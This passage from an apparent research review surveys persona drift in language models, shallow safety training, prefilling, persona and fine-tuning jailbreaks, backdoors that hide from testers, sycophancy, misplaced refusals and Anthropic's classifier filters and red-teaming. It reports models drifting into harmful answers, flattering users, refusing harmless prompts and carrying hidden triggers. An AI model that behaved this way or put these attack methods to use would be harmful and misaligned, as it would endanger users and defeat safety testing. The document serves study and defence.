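Reminding the model only after it had drifted brought no clear benefit over reminding it on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder mattered more, and the written corrections were by far the most effective. But the model that wrote them was shown which of the 18 rated symptoms had changed, and the final score was based on the same symptoms, so some of the advantage may come from targeting the scored symptoms directly. Even with these corrections, the score fell by more than a quarter.

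### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B stay in their default role of assistant, as opposed to an assigned role such as an ADHD student.

They first instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each of them. For every character, they averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it really took on the role. They also averaged its activations when it answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that default average and the average of all the characters:

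axis = average as the assistant − average over the characters

The position of any new answer along this axis shows how close the model is to its default. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction in which the characters varied most, without using the default. They found a similar direction in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at or near the other, so the axis wasn't just a product of how they defined it.

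They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, even though no one was trying to make it misbehave.

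The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A therapy-like conversation may therefore seem to drift gradually because the user's messages become more personal and each one has an immediate effect. Attention decay doesn't explain the drift, because the models had no system instructions to lose and coding conversations of similar length caused little drift.

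Lu and colleagues also had models play a character for one turn and then asked them a harmful question. Models further from the assistant end answered more of these questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character mattered too, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant end.

To keep models near their default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, which they call activation capping. With h for the activations at one layer, v for the axis and τ for the minimum, the rule is

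h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. An answer at position 3 moves up to 5, while an answer at position 7 stays where it is because it is already above 5. The researchers applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that assign a villainous character to get a harmful answer. These prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time on the uncapped models, and capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. At that rate, an attack that had worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time. Scores on four tests of mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. But the researchers chose these settings from many because the settings did well on the same tests, and other settings lowered scores more. The tests also didn't include fiction or role-play, where holding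 a model near its assistant character seems most likely to damage performance.

### Long coding sessions

Coding looked safe in Lu and colleagues' conversations, but those lasted only 15 turns, which is short for a coding agent. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 users of the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps.

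Ding and colleagues copied the session's text up to a chosen point, added an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that the question couldn't affect the session. One question asked for the model's favourite programming language. A judge scored the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant). A model that said it had no preferences scored 3, and one that picked Python with enthusiasm scored 0. The researchers subtracted this score from the same model's score after meaningless filler of equal length. A model that averaged 2.8 after filler and 2.0 after the real session would have a gap of 0.8.

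The gap was at least 0.3 in 17 of the 23 models, which came from ten organisations. Models from the same company differed widely. Among Anthropic's, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Opus 4.1's was indistinguishable from zero. Neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted its gap. Command R7B, one of the smallest models, had a gap of −0.15. Being recent and capable did not reliably protect a model. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

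The gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly, which doesn't fit the usual description of gradual drift. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. The models seem to have responded more to the kind of text in their context than to the length of their own history. For most of them, the session also came from a Claude model, so their results partly measure how readily they adopt another model's style.

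Coding agents regularly save space by replacing old parts of a session with a summary, a step called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points, so compaction did not, on average, restore the default.

A short exchange worked much better. Ding and colleagues inserted about 78 tokens that reminded the model that it was an AI without preferences and showed it how to answer with a single command. Nearly all models then scored close to 3, but the reminder practically supplies the answers to the questions, which makes the result less impressive. On four other tests of output format, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of identity worked just as well, so any clear interruption may be enough to bring back the usual style.

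The size of the gap also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, measured across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but some of the other four judges found a gap in the opposite direction. The judges agreed more on which models drifted more. It also isn't obvious that this drift matters in practice, since a programmer may not mind if an agent says it likes Python. A test without a judge found more practical effects. When the researchers asked for one command and nothing else, the real session made four Anthropic models break the format more often, and some other models wrote answers at least ten times as long. Newer models often kept to strict formats. When the work continued the same task, the session text helped models call their tools correctly, probably because it contained file names and error messages they needed.

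### Assigned styles and the default

The ADHD student persona faded, but symptom scores don't show what replaced it. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) compared assigned styles with each model's default in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each and ran them through DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every script three times: once without an assigned style, once as a sarcastic adviser and once as a cold, machine-like one. A judge rated all 90,000 answers on scales from 1 to 7.

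Because the user's messages were identical, the researchers could measure how much a styled answer differed from the default answer to the same message. They used ratings of harm, negative emotion and inappropriate language for the sarcastic style, and ratings of empathy and human likeness for the cold style.

| Model | Sarcastic, early → late | Cold, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
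| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

In every case the style moved towards the default. Two of the models lost more than half their sarcasm, and all three became warmer when they were supposed to be cold. The change was about twice as large in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

Gemini barely softened its sarcasm, which shows that drift isn't inevitable. But stability can also be a problem. In a separate single-message test, Gemini adopted a deliberately harmful persona in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it and DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error every time.

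Reani and colleagues used a sliding window, which removes the oldest messages as a conversation grows. The models therefore never had all 100 turns in context, and some of the change may come from the missing messages.

A slide towards the default can look exactly like the bounded drift that Dongre and colleagues describe. Suppose a model starts at an assigned persona 4 points from its default, and each turn it moves a tenth of the remaining distance to the default. Its distance from the persona then follows their equation with a = 0.4 and b = −0.1. That distance is 2.3 after 8 turns and 3.8 after 28, and it settles at 4 because the model has reached its default.

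### Attractor states

When two models talk to each other, no human brings the conversation back to a task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a pattern it called "spiritual bliss". According to Ko and Geiping, this happened in more than 90% of such conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth.

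Ko and Geiping looked for similar endpoints, or attractors, in other models. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started close to those of other models but ended in a region of its own. It ended in a similar region when they changed the random seed, and models still separated when they had no side to argue. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, kept commenting on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 remained the most combative.

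They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner. If s_A and s_B are the endpoints of models A and B when each talks to its own copy, and m is where A ends up when it talks to B, the pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means that A didn't move towards B, and 1 means that it went all the way. On average, GPT-4.1 nano went about two thirds of the way (0.67) and Claude Haiku about a quarter (0.27). The two models' final answers were on average 24% closer together than the endpoints they reached alone. But models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's endpoint, so the pull explains only part of the movement. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, but every partner moved towards it more than it moved towards them.

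### Reduced drift or a destination

Models assigned a persona drifted toward the default assistant, and models acting as the default assistant drifted away from it when users talked about distress or machine consciousness. Both results make sense if recent messages strongly influence a model's behavior, while post-training determines how it behaves when those messages don't push it elsewhere. Post-training would then affect where models drift more than it reduces drift. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

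Pretraining may partly determine where a model drifts. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B as in the post-trained model. When they pushed base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models described themselves more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants. Post-training may have selected and strengthened a character that was already there. Ko and Geiping's comparison of attractors can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training either, because the models they compared differ in both. None of these experiments ran the same long conversation on one model before and after post-training, which would test the question directly.

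If models do drift toward their default behavior, instructions close to that default should last longest. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild or no symptoms because earlier work had found almost no drift in them. An AI tutor told to withhold solutions is more likely to drift, since a helpful assistant would normally give them. Its operator would do better to repeat the rule every few messages than to rely on a larger model to keep following it.

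## Models before and after RLHF and other safety training

Researchers have compared versions of the same model, usually a small one, with and without safety training to measure how the training affects flattery, bias, forgetting, sensitivity to wording and resistance to attack. Comparing two companies' models can't isolate the effect of the training, because the models also differ in size, data and design.

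### Resistance to human attackers

In an early red-teaming experiment at Anthropic, 324 crowdworkers tried to make language models say harmful things (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model given one example of a conversation, and the second was given 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third wrote 16 answers, and a preference model trained on people's judgements of harm picked the least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF to score well on the same preference model.

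Only the RLHF version became harder to attack as size increased; the other three showed no trend. Picking the best of 16 answers gave the strongest protection at every size, but models using this method often stayed harmless by being evasive. The 14 examples gave no significant protection over the plain model, although they had seemed to help in earlier tests with fixed questions.

The evidence for the trend with size has some weaknesses. Each RLHF model was trained with a preference model of its own size, so the two sizes increased together. Ganguli and colleagues also measure the trend mainly by harmlessness scores from a preference model, and RLHF had trained the models to raise those scores. The attackers weren't very varied, since about 50 of them produced 80% of the attacks.

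Howe and colleagues later saw the same pattern with automated attacks, which makes the result more convincing. In their tests, only models that already had safety training became steadily harder to attack as size increased. Neither experiment included a safety-trained model with more than 52 billion parameters.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request even if safety training has changed very little of it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that the training mostly changes how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer is

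P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) · P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a base model starts half its answers compliantly and 90% of those turn out harmful, so 45% of all its answers are harmful. If training cuts compliant openings to 1 in 1,000 answers and changes nothing else, fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 will be harmful. The model's results on a test with ordinary requests would look almost perfect. But whenever something makes the model start compliantly, it will still continue harmfully 90% of the time.

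To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer that another model had written. They then measured, at each position k in the answer, how far the safety-trained model's prediction of the next token differed from the base model's:

D_k = KL(π_trained(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

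Base models with no safety training gave far fewer harmful answers when their responses were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and the base models had already learned this pattern from their training text. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers simply by making responses more likely to open with a refusal.

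The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. And once a model in RLHF reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the later parts of a harmful answer, so the reward model can't penalise them.

This would explain why different attacks succeed. When an answer from Llama 2 7B chat began with five tokens of harmful text, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Changing the settings that control randomness in word choice could also produce a harmful opening. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps and changed the first tokens most. Wolf and colleagues' theorem shows that a rare behaviour can return in a suitable context, and these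 results suggest that the context can be as short as the start of an answer.

### Deeper safety training

Qi and colleagues tried to repair this by training Llama 2 7B chat on 256 "safety recovery examples", each containing a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They included up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and left it out half the time. To protect the model's other abilities, they also trained it on harmless requests with its original answers.

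| Type of attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (two test sets) | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Altered word-choice settings (two test sets) | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The repaired model differed from the base model at later positions too. It lost little usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair was least effective against optimised text, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo it.

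For that last problem they proposed a different fine-tuning method, which slows learning for any token that has already become much more likely than it was in the safety-trained model. Each token's influence on training is multiplied by

weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight falls to 0.02 when β is 2 but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn new content but could hardly change how its responses began.

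After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this method, compared with 88.9% with ordinary training. Ordinary training on harmless summaries of conversations raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the new method kept it at 3.2% with almost the same quality of summary. Performance dropped more in school maths, where accuracy was 37.4% with the new method and 41.7% with ordinary training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this method, but nobody can impose it on people who download the weights.

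These experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, but the same weakness also occurs in a large model. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model that year, refused less than 25% of the time when its answer already contained 100 tokens of harmful text. This rate can't be compared directly with Qi and colleagues' because the two studies used different requests and judged answers differently.

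Zhang and colleagues also tested how much harmful text a model trained on recovery examples can recover from, starting its answers with up to thousands of tokens of such text. With 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused. The training let the model withstand more harmful text before failing, but did not prevent failure.

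Zhang and colleagues' own method does not change the model's weights. Chat models receive a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and safety training teaches them to decide at that point whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker again partway through an answer, and models often responded by refusing. When they repeated this check at regular intervals, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

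In open models, a simple linear classifier using the activations at the inserted marker separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Activations at the last word of the answer were much less informative. Stopping the answer whenever the classifier flagged the conversation as harmful gave refusal rates close to 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. This worked even in a DeepSeek model that seldom refused when the marker was inserted.

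So a model with shallow safety training still has information about harm later in an answer, but that information has little effect on the next word. This is encouraging for operators, who could run the classifier on every answer. But the classifier only shows that harmful text can be detected from the activations, and an attacker might find harmful text that it misses. It also doesn't protect open-weight models, since whoever runs them can remove it.

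### Sycophancy and model size

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was one of the first failures that seemed to get worse with both size and RLHF. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) cites Perez and colleagues (2022), who found more sycophancy after RLHF in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, and repeats their tests on Google's PaLM models. Each prompt states a user's opinion and asks a question with no objectively correct answer. The score is the share of answers that match the user's opinion.

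Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from PaLM 8B to PaLM 62B, and by a further 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Each step is about three doublings in size, so the increase slowed. PaLM was a base model, so some of the increase with size came before any training as an assistant. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example tasks and answers, then made every model more sycophantic.

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports the opposite trend. In its tests, small open models that can process images scored fantasy characters. The larger ones were much less sycophantic (r = −0.96, p = 0.002), meaning here that they were less inclined to give generous scores that the evidence didn't support. That correlation and p-value imply a sample of only six models. A related measure of the mismatch between scores and evidence had a weaker link with size (r = −0.74, p = 0.09).

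The two tasks may require different abilities. On a question of opinion, a model needs only to infer what the user thinks, while scoring a picture requires it to work out what the picture shows. A larger model should do both better, and understanding the picture would help it resist giving an undeserved score. If so, sycophancy could rise with size on questions of opinion and fall on questions of fact. Koneru and colleagues' irregular results fit this account, since their models had to both interpret the user's objection and assess a scientific claim.

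None of this reliably predicts how sycophantic a current large model will be, because post-training can change sycophancy a great deal without any increase in size. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known example.

### Planted behaviours

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This hid the backdoors from testers, because the models behaved well in tests without the trigger but still misbehaved when it appeared.

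Safety training can only correct behaviour that the model produces during training. If the trigger for a planted behaviour never appears, the model never produces that behaviour and training never penalises it. Shallow safety training fails for much the same reason, since models rarely produce the later parts of harmful answers during training.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues shows how well a trigger can hide a behaviour from testers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The resulting model answered harmfully 7.6% of the time without the trigger and 90.9% with it. For Gemma, the figures were 2.0% and 82.3%. Gemma's rate before fine-tuning was 1.8%, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found the model about as safe as before.

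The behaviour in that experiment was planted after safety training, so the experiment doesn't test whether a planted behaviour can survive such training. *Conditional misalignment* comes closer to testing this, because DeepSeek-V3.1, a model of 671 billion parameters, was still misaligned in coding tasks after training on good behaviour. Nobody had planted that trigger deliberately, but the result shows that later training can leave a conditional behaviour in place in a large model. Neither result shows whether such behaviours are harder to remove from larger models.

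### Five measures of trustworthiness

People who choose between answers for RLHF may not be judging whether an answer is unbiased or protects someone's privacy. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested how training on a widely used set of preferences affects such qualities. They trained three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured each model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and after either standard RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the same pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

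| Quality | What the test counted | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failures to call a wrong action wrong | Improved by 31% |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Almost none |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with biased statements | Worsened by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices among true and false answers | Worsened by 25% |
| Privacy | Leaks of private details in a conversation | Worsened by 12% |

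Most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness came from the supervised step rather than from reinforcement learning. Toxicity rose slightly in the supervised step and fell again in preference training. It rose because even the preferred answers contained some toxic text. By an automatic rating, 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the increase in stereotypes reflects sycophancy. The test measured how often models said they agreed with a biased statement, and a model trained to be agreeable might say yes to almost anything.

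The same habit of saying yes could also explain the improvement in ethics. In that test, the models read descriptions of 983 actions, all of them wrong, and answered whether each was against human morality. The score was how often they said no, so lower was better. A model that said yes to every question would get a perfect score for ethics and the worst possible score for stereotypes. Both results may therefore partly reflect how readily the models say yes. Adding morally acceptable actions to the ethics test would help to separate this from moral judgement.

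Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier work found that size alone doesn't make models more trustworthy on the qualities that got worse in their study. But that finding doesn't show that RLHF would change a large model in the same way. Developers of large models also use far more varied data, some of it meant to prevent these problems. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of training on this dataset than about RLHF in general.

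### Behaviours triggered in the wrong context

Varied data can also cause problems. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing a dangerous request. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental features of these datasets and then use a behaviour where it doesn't belong.

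When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The error depended on small details of wording. The model rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries, but never rejected "2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?" in 20 tries each. This commercial model was therefore extremely fragile on a sum it could clearly do.

Murray and colleagues built a tool to search for such failures. It writes prompts that combine features such as "asks for a yes or no answer", scores the replies, and uses the features that drew the worst replies more often in the next round. The search found misplaced behaviour in every commercial model they tried, from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 families. All 75 final prompts for unjustified refusals triggered them in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and the small version of Grok 4.1, but only 13% did in Gemini 3 and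 1% in Opus 4.5. These prompts were selected for causing failures, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would see one. However, when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each new version 100 times, most types of failure still appeared in tens of percent of replies.

The researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3 because its developers released all its training data. A second tool takes a bad reply, finds the 1,000 most similar features among the training replies, and counts which features the matching prompts share. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

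Another dataset made Tülu 3 sensitive to the formatting of maths problems. It uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. Many of the dataset's answers run a Python program, which Tülu 3 cannot do. When the researchers added LaTeX to problems without changing their meaning, the model wrote such programs 50% more often, made up their results and got more problems wrong. In a similar test, formatting logic questions like a data-extraction task made Tülu 3 answer much more briefly and lowered its accuracy by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed.

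Training a model to avoid one failure can cause another. About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training prompts teach it to contradict users when they are wrong, partly to reduce sycophancy. Around 250 of them deny false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining with some of the invention examples removed, or with added questions about real inventions and correct answers. Either change made the models deny fewer true claims, and they still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

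Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example answers. All three had clearly learned the three accidental habits that were tested. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious trend with size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. Adding Anthropic's published system instructions made Claude models fail much less often, so people who use the models through a finished product may see fewer failures than these tests suggest.

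Here the small model's behavior predicted that of the large ones well, probably because the behavior came from training data that all three sizes shared. A small model trained on different data would have behaved differently.

### Fine-tuning and sensitivity to wording

Accidental habits make a model more sensitive to wording, but fine-tuning can also reduce that sensitivity. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each model saw only one version of the instruction during training. Choi then tested it with several paraphrases and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of its performance across them.

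Before training, sensitivity fell sharply as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training cut it by 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but had no reliable effect at 8 billion, perhaps because that model already had little sensitivity. At that size, models trained with a short instruction differed reliably in sensitivity from those trained with a longer, stricter one, in all three repetitions.

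Even the direction of the effect can depend on how it is measured. On a second task, judging products in an online shop, fine-tuning seemed to make the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive when it wrote its answers freely. The increase did not appear when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers, although average accuracy was similar and over 99.8% of the free answers were valid.

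Training on a single instruction made the two smaller models much steadier, but it did not do the same for the 8-billion-parameter model, so results from the smaller models alone would have been misleading. The experiments also cover only narrow search tasks, so they provide little evidence about how general safety training affects sensitivity to wording.

### RL's Razor

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can teach a model the same task but affect its other abilities to different degrees. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with a wide range of settings. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on tests of existing abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

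Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has written itself. This training can only make an answer more likely if the model already produces it sometimes. Supervised training uses answers from elsewhere, which may be very unlike anything the model would write. The principle is named after Occam's razor because, among the many ways to solve a task, on-policy training tends to find the one closest to the starting model.

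They studied this in a toy network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. Suppose the network starts by giving each even digit a probability of 12% and each odd digit 8%. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling them gives each even digit 20%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is

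ln(0.20 / 0.12) = 0.51

Supervised training might instead teach the network to answer 0 for every even digit. That is equally correct, but the divergence is

ln(1 / 0.12) = 2.12

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if you keep only a model's correct answers and rescale their probabilities, you get the error-free distribution closest to the original. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the error-free solution closest to the original model. This second proof assumes conditions that real neural networks don't generally meet.

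The toy network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, so the researchers could measure how much of this it forgot. Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence on the new task, whichever training method they used. The close fit that Lambert quotes (R² = 0.96) comes from this toy network, where the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well (R² = 0.34 to 0.58). In the 3-billion-parameter language model, the fit with KL divergence was looser (R² = 0.71).

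Two further experiments support the explanation. In the toy network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language model, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong answers. A developer could therefore get much of reinforcement learning's benefit by choosing supervised examples similar to what the model already writes.

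This helps to explain why Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after both kinds of training, since the models they compared differed in training data and in how much they had learned. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods and compared models that performed equally well on the new task. The mathematics answers they used for supervised training came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so they may have been unusually far from what a 3-billion-parameter model would write.

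Supervised training on science questions produced the same trade-off between gaining new abilities and keeping old ones in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger models started from higher scores. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether the link between divergence and forgetting holds in the largest models.

Staying close to the starting model preserves useful abilities, but it may also preserve unwanted behaviour. Changing the opening is enough to turn a harmful answer into a refusal, so training that favours the smallest sufficient change would tend to alter little after the opening. This may partly explain why safety training is shallow, although Shenfeld and colleagues did not study refusals. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples had to come from outside the model, because a model that reliably refuses will almost never write the first half of a harmful answer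 itself.

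## Tests of input and output filters

Safety training changes a model's weights, while a filter only blocks some of its inputs or outputs. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one in fifty rewordings of a request will still do so behind a filter, but the user may receive a refusal instead. The fragility matters whenever the filter misses a dangerous answer or someone runs the model without the filter. A filter can also cause a new kind of failure by blocking a harmless answer.

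### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested two generations of filters on its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Its training data is based on a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow an explanation of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests covered by the rules, with harmful and harmless answers. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples and add simulated attacks. When a new danger appears, developers can add a rule and generate new training data instead of collecting examples by hand.

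The researchers train two classifiers on these data. One checks the user's input. The other checks the output while the model is still writing, because users see each word as it appears. After every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training loss adds up the errors of all these estimates:

loss = λ · L_text + sum over t of L(y, p_t)

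Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and L is the penalty for a wrong estimate. L_text, which has weight λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and helps prevent overfitting.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions on a subject. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a real product. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) mentions that participants in a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

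Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different layers switched on.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The attackers had written these prompts to get past a safety-trained model, which makes safety training look almost useless here. The first figure is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the filters, so even an unguarded model often gave no harmful answer.

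An improved version used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, the attack success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with the filters. The starting rate was much higher than 14% because the researchers had discarded prompts that didn't work on an unguarded model. In both tests, the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that had got past safety training.

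The improved filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing required. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so students and chemists would notice the filters more than most users.

### The two-stage system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a second generation of filters that checks each answer together with its prompt, since an answer can look harmless by itself. Running a full classifier this way on every exchange took about 50% more compute than the first-generation filters, so the researchers added a check that runs first and uses much less compute.

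This first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations the model has already computed, much like the one Zhang and colleagues applied partway through an answer. In training, its scores are averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word is unlikely to stop an answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

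final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only passes exchanges on to the next one. In a month of tests on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

Out of 10 million queries, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000. These 5,000 are an upper limit on false alarms, since some refusals will be correct. But if harmful queries are rare, most refusals will be mistakes. Suppose one query in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those. The 5,000 refused queries would then include 95 harmful ones and 4,905 harmless ones.

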